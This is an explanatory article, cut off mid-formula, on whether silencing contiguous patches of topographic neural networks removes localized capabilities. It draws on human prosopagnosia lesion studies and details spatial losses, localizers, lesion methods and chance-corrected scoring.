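# Lesioning Contiguous Patches of Topographic Neural Networks: Are Capabilities Localized?

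## What topographic networks are and why researchers damage them

A topographic neural network is an artificial neural network in which every unit has a fixed place on a two-dimensional grid and nearby units respond to similar things. In a network trained on photographs, one region may respond mostly to faces and another mostly to places. Researchers sometimes silence a region, which is called lesioning or ablation, and then measure what the network can still do. If they silence the face region, the network may lose the ability to recognize faces and almost nothing else, or it may get somewhat worse at many things.

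A unit is an artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum to produce a single number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels of an image as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs an answer, such as the name of the person in the picture. Training adjusts the weights over many images to lower the loss, a score that is high when the network does its task badly.

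In an ordinary network, a unit's position in its layer matters only for which part of the image the unit responds to. If two units that cover the same part swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes exactly what it did before. In a topographic network, position matters more. Its designers lay the units out on a grid, called the sheet, and usually add a spatial smoothness penalty to the loss, which rewards similar responses in neighbouring units. Some designs restrict the wiring instead. For instance, *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and gives each convolutional layer its own sheet, with a size based on the area of human visual cortex.

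To find a face region on a sheet, researchers show the network faces and, for contrast, objects, places and written characters. This set of contrasting inputs is called a localizer. A unit is face-selective if its activation is higher for faces than for the rest by a stated statistical test. Researchers then map the sheet by colouring each unit according to how strongly it favours faces, and a face region is an area where selective units cluster. Because selectivity is only a comparison, a face-selective unit can also respond to other things. For example, a unit with an average activation of 5 for faces and 3 for chairs can pass the test.

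### The brain as the model

The layout imitates the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, where nearby neurons often respond to similar things. Margalit and colleagues review the main findings for vision. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage, neurons that respond most strongly to edges of similar tilt lie side by side, and the preferred tilt changes smoothly across the surface except at scattered pinwheel-like points. In the ventral temporal cortex, a later stage on the underside of the human brain, neurons selective for faces, places, limbs and written words form patches of characteristic size and number.

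Nobody has settled why the cortex has this order. One theory is that long fibres take up space and energy, so a brain that keeps its connections short will tend to have neurons with related jobs near one another. Margalit and colleagues built their network on the hypothesis that the visual system balances the usefulness of its representations against the length of its connections.

The best-known patch is the fusiform face area, which in most people responds more strongly on the right side of the brain than on the left. Injury in or around it can cause prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise faces. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* (Jansari, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who had extreme difficulty recognising people he knew but was excellent at recognising objects. He also identified upside-down faces as quickly and accurately as healthy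 people did, so he had not lost all face recognition.

Patients like him are the reason anyone expects a capability to have a location. Researchers have long disputed how pure these patients' deficits are. Geskin and Behrmann (2017) cite a 1991 review that lists 27 cases of prosopagnosia without a matching loss for objects, but they also cite investigators who found trouble with non-face images too. One suspicion is that the patients have lost a general ability to tell similar-looking things apart, and that the loss is just most noticeable with faces. Busigny and Rossion (2010) reject that explanation in *Acquired Prosopagnosia Is Not due to a General Impairment in Fine-Grained Recognition*.

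### Where the lesions lie

Some people develop prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition, after brain injuries that miss the right fusiform face area, which suggests that the ability does not reside in that area alone. In *Looking beyond the face area*, Cohen, Soussand and colleagues (2019) searched the literature for people who had lost face recognition after a focal brain injury and whose lesions were visible in published images. They found 44 cases in 19 studies and traced each lesion onto a common brain atlas. They located the right fusiform face area on the same atlas by pooling the results of 720 imaging studies. Of the 44 lesions, 29 overlapped the area and 15 did not. No single region was common to all 44.

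The split of 29 to 15 is rough. Doctors may be more likely to write up a patient whose damage is in the textbook location. This bias, which Cohen and colleagues raise, would make the 15 too low. Other errors could make it too high. The atlas gives an average position for the face area, but the true position differs from person to person. For 32 of the patients, the tracing came from flat slices in journal figures, so a lesion may have reached the face area outside the printed slices.

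But it would take many such errors to reduce 15 to zero, and individual patients support the same conclusion. *Acquired Prosopagnosia with Structurally Intact and Functional Fusiform Face Area*, by de Gelder, Huis In 't Veldt and colleagues, reports a patient with damage on both sides of the brain whose fusiform face area was intact and working. *Evidence for Individual Face Discrimination in Non-Face Selective Areas of the Visual Cortex*, by Dricot, Sorger and colleagues (2008), describes a woman known as PS, whose lesion includes the right occipital face area, another region that responds preferentially to faces, but spares the fusiform face area.

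Researchers who study only people with prosopagnosia can't learn how often people can still recognize faces after damage to the face area. Martinaud, Pouliquen and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Agnosia and Posterior Cerebral Artery Infarcts*, instead tested people who had had strokes in the artery that feeds the back of the brain. They report six patients with lesions of the right fusiform face area, all of whom had a deficit with faces, which is a strong association for so small a group. But another patient, with damage to the face areas on both sides, had no deficit, and three patients with no damage to either area had difficulties with faces.

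Cohen and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true, for how a lesion outside the fusiform face area can cause the same loss. Several regions may each do a separate and necessary part of the work. Or the lesion may disrupt the fusiform face area by depriving it of normal input. An artificial network could fail in either way, since every layer depends on the one before it.

Cohen and colleagues concluded that the 44 lesions belong to one brain network. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find which regions rise and fall in activity together with each lesion's location, and all 44 locations were linked in this way to the right fusiform face area. That conclusion is now in some doubt. In January 2026 a team led by Martijn van den Heuvel published a critique of the technique, called lesion network mapping. As The Transmitter reported in *Methodological flaw may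 upend network mapping tool* (2026), the team found that it yields nearly the same network for any condition, and even for made-up lesions at random places. The method's defenders, including Michael Fox, who co-wrote the prosopagnosia study, reply that proper comparison with other lesions removes the problem. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, found that outside researchers place the truth somewhere between the two positions. Cohen and colleagues did compare their cases with 135 ordinary strokes and 155 lesions that had caused other symptoms, so theirs is one of the better-protected uses of the method. The count of 29 and 15 doesn't depend on the method, because it needs only the outlines of the lesions and the position of the face area.

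### Choosing patients by where the damage is

Most of the famous cases were reported because their symptoms were striking. The Back of the Brain project, a British study of 64 people with posterior cerebral artery strokes, instead chose patients by the site of the lesion and tested all of them on words, objects and faces with closely matched tasks. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021) explain in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* that recruiting people for a selective symptom leaves out those with a similar lesion and no symptom, and those whose symptoms are broad.

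The results look very different from the case reports. Of the 64 patients, 22 had deficits in all three domains, 15 had deficits in two, and 21 had none. Six had a deficit for words alone, and none had one for faces alone or objects alone. Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023) then related these scores to the brain scans in *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions in posterior cerebral artery stroke*. Total lesion volume was the strongest predictor of performance across all three domains. Location also mattered, with damage on the left side being worse for words, for example.

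These results do not rule out local specialisation in the brain. Robotham and colleagues point out that no patient in the group had a lesion confined to the fusiform face area, although nine had lesions that overlapped it on the right. The study therefore could not test whether damage to that area alone would cause a deficit only for faces. Although deficits confined to one domain were rare, uneven losses were common. Of the 43 patients with at least one deficit, Rice and colleagues found 34 whose performance in two domains differed by more than the variation among healthy people would explain.

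The project also shows how much the apparent selectivity of a deficit depends on which other abilities are tested. If the researchers had left out objects and compared only words with faces, then by their table 15 patients would have had a deficit for words alone and three for faces alone. In total, 18 patients would have appeared to have a selective deficit, compared with six on the full set of tests. Researchers who damage an artificial network and check only one or two other abilities can make the same mistake.

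A stroke is a poor experiment. The damage follows the blood vessels and often cuts the fibres beneath the cortex as well as the cortex itself, and doctors rarely know how well the patient recognised faces beforehand. The Back of the Brain project tested patients at least nine months after their strokes, when their brains had had time to compensate. In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence any set of units, compare the same network before and after, then switch the units back on and try the neighbouring patch. The network does not recover unless someone trains it again. The ability to run such experiments on a map somewhat like the brain's is much of the appeal of lesioning a topographic network.

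### What a patch lesion tests

Reports of face regions in brains or networks tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that some units are selective, meaning they respond more to faces than to other things. The second is that these units lie together on the sheet. The third is that face recognition depends on that region and little else, so a network that loses the region can no longer recognise faces.

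A localizer can show that selective units exist, and the map shows whether they cluster, but neither shows much about whether the network depends on them. A network could have many face-selective units scattered over the sheet and no face region. It could also have a compact face region and still recognise faces without it, because units elsewhere, with weaker or more mixed responses, hold enough of the same information.

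Dricot and colleagues found a hint of such a reserve in people. Brain tissue responds less and less to a repeated picture, so a region that responds more to a series of different faces than to one repeated face must in some way distinguish between them. They saw this stronger response to different faces in part of the lateral occipital complex, a region that doesn't count as face-selective, both in healthy people and in PS. Her face recognition is still impaired, so the signal there was evidently not enough for normal recognition.

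Conversely, the face region may be necessary for faces but also useful for much else, as the unit that responds at 5 to faces and 3 to chairs suggests. In that case, silencing the region also makes the network worse with chairs.

Only damage can settle the matter. In the simplest test, researchers choose a patch, a connected region of the sheet picked by its position, and silence the units in it. They measure the capability in question and a range of others before and after. For example, a hypothetical network might get 80% of its answers right on faces, on objects and on scenes. If silencing the face region lowers accuracy on faces to 20% and leaves the other two at 78% or 79%, the deficit is selective. If accuracy falls to 65% on faces, 70% on objects and 72% on scenes, and all three keep falling as the patch grows, the deficit is graded. Real results can fall anywhere between these two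 patterns, and evidence from the stroke patients suggests that many will.

The difference matters for unlearning, which means removing certain capabilities from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, while keeping the rest. If capabilities occupy compact regions of the sheet, an engineer could find the right region with a localizer, silence it with little damage to other abilities, and check that the knowledge is gone. If they don't, a small lesion leaves part of the dangerous capability in place, and a lesion large enough to remove all of it also removes useful abilities. An engineer might still use the map to find roughly where a capability is, but couldn't remove it cleanly.

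## What a spatial smoothness penalty makes local, and what it leaves free

The effect of lesioning a patch depends on what its units learned in training. Designers of topographic networks have made maps by penalizing long connections, neighbouring units that respond differently, or neighbouring units with different incoming weights. None of these penalties includes a term for faces, nouns or any other category. The network learns categories from its training images or text, and the penalty affects where the units that respond to them lie and how similar those units are.

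### Penalizing long connections

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, built the Interactive Topographic Network, which recognises faces, objects and scenes. Its early layers are an ordinary image-recognition network with no map. Above them sit three layers with a sheet of 32 by 32 positions each, which model the part of the primate brain that contains the face patches. Every connection on or between these sheets adds a wiring cost to the loss:

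cost = D² × W² / (1 + W²)

D is the distance between the two units and W is the weight of their connection. The designers sum this cost over all the connections, multiply the sum by a constant that sets the strength of the penalty, and add the result to the loss for recognition errors.

Doubling the distance between two units quadruples the penalty on their connection. The penalty also rises with the connection's weight, but more slowly once the weight is large. At a fixed distance, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the penalty by about 50, while raising it from 1 to 10 only doubles it. The network can therefore keep some strong long-distance connections if they reduce its errors enough.

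The wiring cost alone produced only weak maps. One possible reason is that two adjacent units can have equally low wiring costs but respond to opposite things, for example if both receive short connections from the same two inputs, one with weights of 1 and −1 and the other with −1 and 1. Clear maps appeared when Blauch and colleagues also required every connection from one sheet to the next to be positive, as most long-range connections in the cortex are. Neighbours that add up the same nearby inputs with positive weights tend to respond alike.

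This penalty is the only one of the three that directly limits how information travels. After training, Blauch and colleagues could delete all but the strongest 1% of connections with minimal loss of performance. Yet information about each domain remained spread over the sheet. For each point on the last sheet, they tried to distinguish individual categories using only the nearest 10% of units. Accuracy was well above chance for faces, objects and scenes in every neighbourhood, including those far from the matching region.

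### Penalizing different responses

In their Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network (TDANN), Margalit and colleagues constrain the units' responses but not their connections. For each batch of training images, they compute two numbers for every pair of units in a neighbourhood of the sheet. One is the correlation between the units' responses, which is 1 if the responses rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The other is the pair's proximity, 1/(1 + distance). The penalty is low if closer pairs have more highly correlated responses.

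Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the same idea to a small language model. They write the spatial loss of a layer as

SL = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

where r is the list of response correlations, d is the list of inverse distances for the same pairs, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. The factor of ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1. Margalit and colleagues leave it out, so their version runs from 0 to 2.

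The formula compares nearby pairs of units with distant pairs and doesn't set how similar any pair must be. An earlier penalty required each pair's correlation to match its proximity. Margalit and colleagues found that in layers with small sheets, where all the units are close together, a network could satisfy that penalty only with pathologically high correlations, so they adopted the relative version.

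A response penalty doesn't guarantee category regions either. The TDANN learns from unlabelled photographs. When Margalit and colleagues trained a version to name objects instead, with the same penalty at the same strength, they found no category-selective patches in the layer where the original had them.

### Penalizing different incoming weights

A unit's response depends on its incoming weights, so a designer can also smooth the weights. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, do this with a penalty called TopoLoss. They place each unit's list of incoming weights at the unit's position, which turns the layer's weights into a sheet with depth. They then blur the sheet by shrinking it threefold in each direction and enlarging it again, and compare the result with the original:

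L = −(1/N) Σ cos(Cᵢ, Cᵢ′)

Cᵢ is one slice of the weight sheet, Cᵢ′ is the same slice after blurring, and N is the number of slices. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular as vectors. Blurring hardly changes a sheet whose weights already vary smoothly, so its loss is near −1. The constant τ sets the weight of this term relative to the ordinary training loss.

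Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, also smooth the weights, but they do it by comparing neighbouring units' weights directly. Each unit in their networks receives connections only from a small area of the layer below.

Two units with the same inputs and incoming weights respond identically, apart from any constant offset, so smooth weights tend to give smooth responses. But responses can be smooth without smooth weights. Suppose one unit receives input only from an eye detector and its neighbour only from a nose detector. Eyes and noses usually appear together, so the two units respond alike to most photographs and satisfy a response penalty, but they violate a weight penalty because their weights have nothing in common. Damage further upstream can therefore affect them differently, since silencing the eye detector would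 disable the first unit and spare the second.

Neither approach restricts where neighbouring units send their output. In the language models of Deb and colleagues, the penalty also covers only the weights in the first half of each block's feed-forward part. They chose these weights because earlier work suggested that the feed-forward parts of a language model store its knowledge of the world. The attention layers, which move information between words, have no map.

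### Four units on a line

A small example shows how little we can conclude from a low spatial loss. Four units sit at positions 1 to 4. Proximity is 1/2 for neighbours, 1/3 for units two steps apart, and 1/4 for the units at the two ends. Suppose the units form two pairs, with a response correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between units of different pairs.

If the pairs sit at positions {1,2} and {3,4}, the two lists are:

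- d = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2
- r = 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9

The entries are in the order 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4. The correlation between the lists is about 0.68, so the loss is ½(1 − 0.68), or about 0.16. The loss is above zero because units 2 and 3 are neighbours but respond differently.

If units 2 and 3 swap positions and keep all their connections, the pairs sit at {1,3} and {2,4}, and the correlation between the lists falls to about −0.49. The loss more than quadruples, to about 0.74, although the swap doesn't change what the network computes.

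The loss also constrains similarity only loosely. If the correlation in the example were 0.12 within a pair and 0.10 otherwise, the first arrangement would still have a loss of 0.16, because corr does not depend on the scale of the numbers. Neighbours would then be only slightly more alike than distant units.

Margalit and colleagues used this freedom to set up their sheets. They took a network trained without any spatial penalty, repeatedly swapped the positions of two units in the same neighbourhood, and undid the swap if it raised the spatial loss. They made 500 such attempts in each of 10,000 randomly chosen neighbourhoods. This made the map smoother without changing any weights. (They then froze the positions, reset the weights to random values and trained the network from scratch with the penalty.) Silencing the same group of units before and after the swaps would have caused exactly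 the same errors. The swaps would only have made the group easier to find as a patch. A low spatial loss therefore doesn't show that the computation is local.

### Measuring how clustered a map is

The usual score for a finished map has the same limitation. Moran's I measures whether neighbouring positions have similar values, such as how strongly each unit favours verbs over nouns:

I = (N/S) × Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

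N is the number of units, xᵢ is the value at position i, and x̄ is the average value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of these weights. Rathi and colleagues count units that touch at an edge or a corner as neighbours. A random arrangement scores near 0 and a strongly clustered one near 1. A negative score means neighbours tend to differ.

If both units in one pair have a face preference of 1 and both units in the other have 0, the first arrangement of the four-unit line scores 0.33, and the second, in which the values alternate, scores −1. The first score is below 1 because one of the three links between neighbours crosses the border between the 1s and the 0s. On a large sheet with large patches, only a small share of these links cross a border, so the score can approach 1.

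The clustering score depends heavily on how the map is processed. For the verb-noun contrast, Rathi and colleagues report 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.11 for the same network trained without the spatial penalty. When they blurred the responses to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scan, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60. Most of the 0.60 comes from the blur, so that score alone is not good evidence that the network trained without the penalty has a map of its own.

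A high score also doesn't require strongly selective units. Topoformer-BERT, an earlier language model whose map comes from local wiring, scored 0.66 on the same contrast without blurring, although only about 11% of its units passed the statistical test for a preference. Its weak preferences varied smoothly over the sheet. An experimenter who wants to damage a noun region therefore needs to know how many selective units the region contains, as well as the map's Moran's I.

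### How training can change the computation

Training with a smoothness penalty adjusts the weights while the units' positions stay fixed, so it can change how units respond as well as how they are arranged. In principle, the result could be equivalent to the non-topographic twin with its units in a better order, but reordering can lower the spatial loss only as far as the existing correlations between units allow. If all the units respond independently, for example, no order is much better than another. To lower the loss further, training has to create groups of units that respond alike.

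Effective dimensionality is a way to check whether this has happened. It measures how many independent patterns of variation the units' responses contain:

ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction (an eigenvalue of the responses' covariance matrix). The effective dimensionality is 4 for four unrelated units with equal variation and 1 for four identical units. If all units in the example's two pairs vary equally, the values of λ are 2.1, 1.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective dimensionality is about 2.2. The formula does not use the units' positions, so the result is the same for both arrangements.

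A change in effective dimensionality therefore reflects a change in the responses themselves. Margalit and colleagues report that it was 27.8 without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it, in the layer they compare with the human face and place areas. In their networks trained to name objects, it fell from 76.8 to 42.7. Deb and colleagues compared networks with penalties of different strengths and found that, in both vision and language models, effective dimensionality was related to map smoothness but not significantly to accuracy. This suggests that the drop isn't just a sign of poorer learning, even though spatially penalized networks are often less accurate.

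Rearranging units couldn't lower a network's accuracy, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the computation has changed. The TDANN's median accuracy in naming objects was 43.9%, against 48.5% without the spatial loss. TopoLM's prediction loss on unseen text was 3.075, against 2.966 without the spatial loss.

If neighbouring units respond alike, some of them should be dispensable. In one of two tests of this idea, Deb and colleagues set the smallest weights in trained networks to zero and measured the drop in performance. The drop was smaller in topographic networks than in networks trained without the penalty. They call the procedure "lesioning", but it removes small weights from anywhere in the sheet rather than from one contiguous patch, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a whole region were silenced.

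Deb and colleagues' other test examines redundancy between neighbours more directly. They reduced the resolution of the weight sheets in a language model, GPT-Neo, so that fewer distinct weights replaced many. Cutting the weights of the topographic layers by 80% reduced the whole model from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million, and performance largely held up when the map was strong. The reduction is modest because these layers contain only about 29 million parameters. The method also works only for transformers, the type of network that underlies modern language models. In convolutional vision networks it reduced performance to zero, which they attribute to the architecture.

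Lu and colleagues silenced units instead of weights. When they silenced half of the units in regions of the first sheet where neighbours preferred edges of nearly the same tilt, the network kept 90.91% of its original accuracy. When they did the same in regions with varied preferences, it kept only 57.87%. Redundancy probably explains part of the difference, but the varied regions were mostly those that respond to the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, so damage there would hurt accuracy even if the units were somewhat redundant.

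### Separate sheets for separate layers

Most topographic networks have many sheets, and a patch lies on only one of them. TopoLM has 12 blocks, each with one sheet for the attention layer and one for the feed-forward layer. Every sheet has 28 by 28 positions. Each layer outputs 784 numbers, which the network adds to a running list of 784 numbers called the residual stream. Later layers take their input from this list.

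If the unit that feeds a given slot of the stream had the same position on every sheet, the network could form one smooth pattern early on and repeat it in every later layer. All the sheets would then have a low spatial loss, although only one had been organized. Rathi and colleagues trained a version like this and saw the same pattern of verb and noun areas throughout the network. To prevent this, they shuffle the positions separately for each layer before training, so each layer has to form its own map.

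Because of the shuffling, 5-by-5 patches of units at the same coordinates on two sheets feed different sets of 25 slots in the stream, which overlap by less than one slot on average. An experimenter therefore can't damage one function by silencing the same coordinates on every sheet, and has to locate the relevant patch on each sheet separately.

Silencing a patch also removes only what that layer would have added to the stream. The same 25 slots still hold what earlier layers put there, and later layers can add more. So an ability may survive the lesion simply because other layers also contribute to it.

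The sheets of the Interactive Topographic Network line up better than those of the TDANN. A connection between units at the same coordinates on adjacent sheets has zero length and adds no penalty, so the face, object and scene regions of successive layers roughly overlap, as Blauch and colleagues found. In the TDANN, no part of the loss rewards such alignment. Margalit and colleagues did estimate that stronger spatial penalties would shorten the wiring between layers, but they calculated this from imaginary fibres placed between clusters of active units, not from the network's real connections. A later design, Topo-Omni, uses a single sheet, so it has no separate maps to align.

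### What to expect when a patch falls silent

If the units in a patch are near-copies of one another, damage to part of the patch should do little harm. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up the activations of 25 similar units and responds properly as long as the sum is at least half its normal value. It would still respond properly with 12 of the 25 silenced, but not with 13. Real units are less alike and real thresholds less sharp, so the decline should be more gradual, but most of the loss should still come late, when few copies remain. For the same reason, silencing a whole patch should harm its function more than silencing the same number of units scattered over the sheet, since scattered damage leaves most copies in every patch intact. The non-topographic twin should show no such difference, because a patch there is an arbitrary set of units.

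Low effective dimensionality suggests that a lesion will impair more object categories. The TDANN's responses have an effective dimensionality of only about 13, but they can be used to classify objects into 1,000 categories, though not very accurately. Many categories must therefore share the same few response patterns, and a lesion that removes one pattern should affect every category that depends on it. This is only a tendency, because effective dimensionality gives little weight to weak patterns, and a weak pattern may be what distinguishes two similar objects.

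The connections between layers also make a clean loss less likely. In TopoLM, every unit can receive input from the whole residual stream, so later layers can use relevant information from outside the silenced patch, though after training they can do so only through the weights they already have. In the Interactive Topographic Network, units that respond strongly to faces also tend to have larger weights into the layer that identifies the face, with a correlation above 0.7. Face recognition in this network therefore relies mainly on the face region and partly on the rest of the sheet, which fits the strong but graded deficits that Blauch and colleagues found when they damaged the network.

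## How a patch is chosen, damaged and scored

Lesioning a patch requires choosing how to find selective units, which units to damage, how to change their activations and how to score the resulting drop in performance. These choices can make the same network look more or less neatly divided into regions.

### Finding the selective units

Rathi and colleagues borrowed a localizer from brain research to find the units in TopoLM that respond to language. They gave the model 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, all 12 words long, and ran a t-test on every unit in each attention and feed-forward layer. A t-test compares the difference between a unit's two average activations with the variation within each set. In a common form,

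t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average activations for sentences and non-words, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. The larger t is, the less likely it is that the difference is down to luck.

TopoLM's 24 sheets hold 18,816 units. If none of these units had a real preference, about 940 would pass a test with a 5% error rate. Rathi and colleagues therefore applied a false-discovery-rate correction to keep the expected share of false positives among the passing units at or below 5%.

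A unit can pass the test with a weak preference. For a given difference between the averages, t grows with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many sentences and non-words would roughly double t. A large localizer can therefore produce a bigger region than a small one in the same network. Blurring the activations before the test, as Rathi and colleagues did for their comparison with brain data, has a similar effect. Blurring would be a mistake in a lesion experiment, because a unit with no preference of its own could pass just because its neighbors have one.

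The units with the highest t-values rank that high partly by chance, because of the particular items in the localizer, so their preferences usually look weaker on new items. Rathi and colleagues therefore measured the selected regions' responses to different stimuli, including ordinary sentences, scrambled words, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. The regions responded more to sentences than to Jabberwocky or non-words, but no more to sentences than to scrambled words, which the localizer alone could not have shown. An experimenter who silences these regions should therefore test knowledge of words as well as grammar.

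If the experimenter uses lesion scores to choose the size or position of the patch, the final result should come from inputs not used to make that choice.

### Choosing the target

The simplest target is a disc, which contains every unit within a fixed distance of the unit with the highest t-value. On a square grid, a disc with a radius of 3 contains 29 units, or 3.7% of a TopoLM sheet. The disc's size is easy to vary, but it includes any unselective units inside it and misses parts of an irregular region.

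A cluster grown one unit at a time follows the shape of the region. Rathi and colleagues start from the most selective unit in a layer and repeatedly add the most selective neighbouring unit until the next one falls below the significance threshold. They then start a new cluster among the remaining units, repeat until no units are left, and discard any cluster with fewer than 10 units. They used this method to describe regions, but an experimenter could also use it to choose a lesion. Stopping after a set number of units, instead of at the threshold, gives a connected patch of exactly that size.

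Another option is to silence the top k% of selective units wherever they lie. The top 5% of a TopoLM sheet is 39 units. This set isn't a patch, even if most of its units happen to fall in one region. Silencing it shows whether the network depends on its most selective units, but not whether it depends on a particular region of the sheet. This set is also the natural choice for a non-topographic twin.

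A localizer usually finds more than one patch. TopoLM has several language-selective clusters, and most of them respond similarly to the stimuli. Silencing one cluster leaves the others intact, so a small deficit may only mean that the remaining clusters perform the same function.

### Changing the activations

The crudest way to silence a unit is to set its activation to zero. For the earlier unit that averages 5 for faces and 3 for chairs, this removes the preference for faces, but it also removes a background level of at least 3 that later units were trained with. Those units may then malfunction simply because their input is unusual. If the experimenter instead sets the unit to 4, its average over an equal mix of faces and chairs, its average activation for each category shifts by only 1. The unit no longer carries any information about the picture, but later layers still receive a familiar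 value. Zeroing is therefore more likely to exaggerate how much the network depends on the unit's information.

Even setting each unit to its average can be unnatural for a whole patch, because 25 units may never all be at their averages together. Activation patching avoids this by copying in the patch's activations from another input, the donor. If the original input and the donor are photographs of two different people, the patch still signals that a face is present, so the swap tests recognition of the individual. If the donor is a photograph of a chair, the swap also tests face detection. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the activations of whole layers of a language model with activations from 15 other prompts. On average the swaps reduced the layer's own contribution to about zero, but individual swaps varied a great deal, so an experimenter needs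 many donors.

A more selective intervention removes one pattern of activity and leaves the units otherwise working:

a′ = a − (a·v)v

The list of activations in the patch is a, and the category direction v is the vector of length 1 that points from the average response to other inputs towards the average response to faces. The product a·v measures how much of the activity lies along that direction. A loss of face recognition after this subtraction shows that the network needs the activity along v, but not that it needs the rest of the patch's activity.

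All these interventions can show that a patch is necessary, meaning that the network performs worse without the patch's normal activity. Patching can also test whether that activity is sufficient. The experimenter records the patch's activations for a face, then runs the network on a chair, replacing the patch's activations with the recorded ones. If the network now gives the person's name, the patch's activity was enough to produce that answer, as long as the rest of the network was working. Adding the category direction rather than subtracting it is a similar test. A patch can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two patches can trigger the answer "face", for example, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

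### Scoring the loss

Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare between tasks. Suppose a lesion lowers accuracy by 35 points on two tests, from 95% to 60% on a choice between two answers and from 80% to 45% on a choice among ten. A network that guesses would score 50% on the first test and 10% on the second, so the first result is much closer to complete failure. A chance-corrected loss takes this into account:

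loss = (intact − lesioned) / (intact − chance)

The loss is 0 if the lesion changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the network to guessing. It is 0.78 (35/45) for the first test above and 0.50 (35/70) for the second.

In an invented example, a network recognises faces and objects, and chance accuracy is 10% on both tests. After a lesion to its face patch, accuracy on faces falls from 80% to 24%, a loss of 56 of the 70 points above chance, or 0.80. Accuracy on objects falls from 75% to 62%, a loss of 13 of 65 points, or 0.20. The lesion's selectivity for faces is the difference between the two losses, 0.60.

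When there are several comparison abilities, the largest of their losses is a safer benchmark than the average. If the same lesion also caused a loss of 0.10 for scenes and 0.70 for bird species, the average loss on the three other tests would be 0.33, and the selectivity would still be fairly high at 0.47. It would be only 0.10 if measured against birds alone. A lesion like this probably damages the ability to tell similar things apart, which has long been a suspected explanation of prosopagnosia.

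The formula is unreliable when the intact network barely beats chance. If intact accuracy is 14% and chance is 10%, a drop of two points counts as a loss of 0.50. The experimenter should repeat the measurement over a range of lesion sizes, from a few units to most of the sheet, because selectivity at one size may vanish at another.

### Comparing the patch with other damage

A selectivity of 0.60 means little until it is compared with the selectivity of other lesions. The invented results below all come from silencing the same number of units, except in the last row.

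| Lesion | Face loss | Object loss | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face patch | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Random units scattered over the sheet | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Equal patch elsewhere on the sheet | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Top face-selective units in the non-topographic twin | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| More scattered units, to match the face patch's average loss | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Damaging scattered units rules out the possibility that losing this many units anywhere would have done the same harm. It is a weak control, though, because it leaves most of each region intact. Damaging a patch of equal size elsewhere is a stricter control because it also removes a whole group of neighbours. It rules out the possibility that losing any contiguous patch damages face recognition.

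The twin's row changes the interpretation of the experiment the most. In this example, the twin's face-selective units are just as separable, with a selectivity of 0.63, so training on faces and objects produced the specialisation and the spatial penalty only gathered the units into one place. Without that row, the penalty could appear to have separated face recognition from other abilities. If silencing the twin's top units had instead caused losses of 0.45 for faces and 0.40 for objects, that would be good evidence that the penalty had made the two abilities easier to separate. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should also silence the top units of the topographic network, so that both networks undergo the same kind of lesion.

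The last row matches overall damage. Silencing the face patch causes an average loss of 0.50 over the two tests, so the experimenter silences scattered units until they also cause an average loss of 0.50. If face recognition then suffered far more than object recognition, it would be the more fragile ability. Such differences are common. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a network with 100 hidden units on items that followed a rule and on exceptions to it, and presented some items 20 times as often as others. As he removed connections, the items the network had learned last tended to fail first. Exceptions failed before regular items of the same frequency, and rare items before frequent ones of the same kind. A vision network that saw few faces in training might therefore lose face recognition first, wherever the damage was.

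Experimenters can use much of the same procedure on networks without a map. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, estimated how important each weight in six language models was for English, Chinese and French. They then zeroed the top 1% of the weights that mattered for all three languages, and compared the resulting models with intact and randomly damaged ones. In one model, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. That is worse than treating every token as equally likely, which would give a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, usually a few hundred thousand at most. Comparing abilities after damage this severe shows very little, which is another reason to start with small lesions.

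### Gradual and sudden losses

The shape of the curve over lesion sizes depends on how an ability fails as its units disappear. Researchers who study brain injury have the same problem, and they usually have to assume an answer. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, used 5,500 images of real strokes to simulate deficits under several assumptions. They began with the share of the critical region that a lesion covers:

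R = Σ xₖmₖ / Σ mₖ

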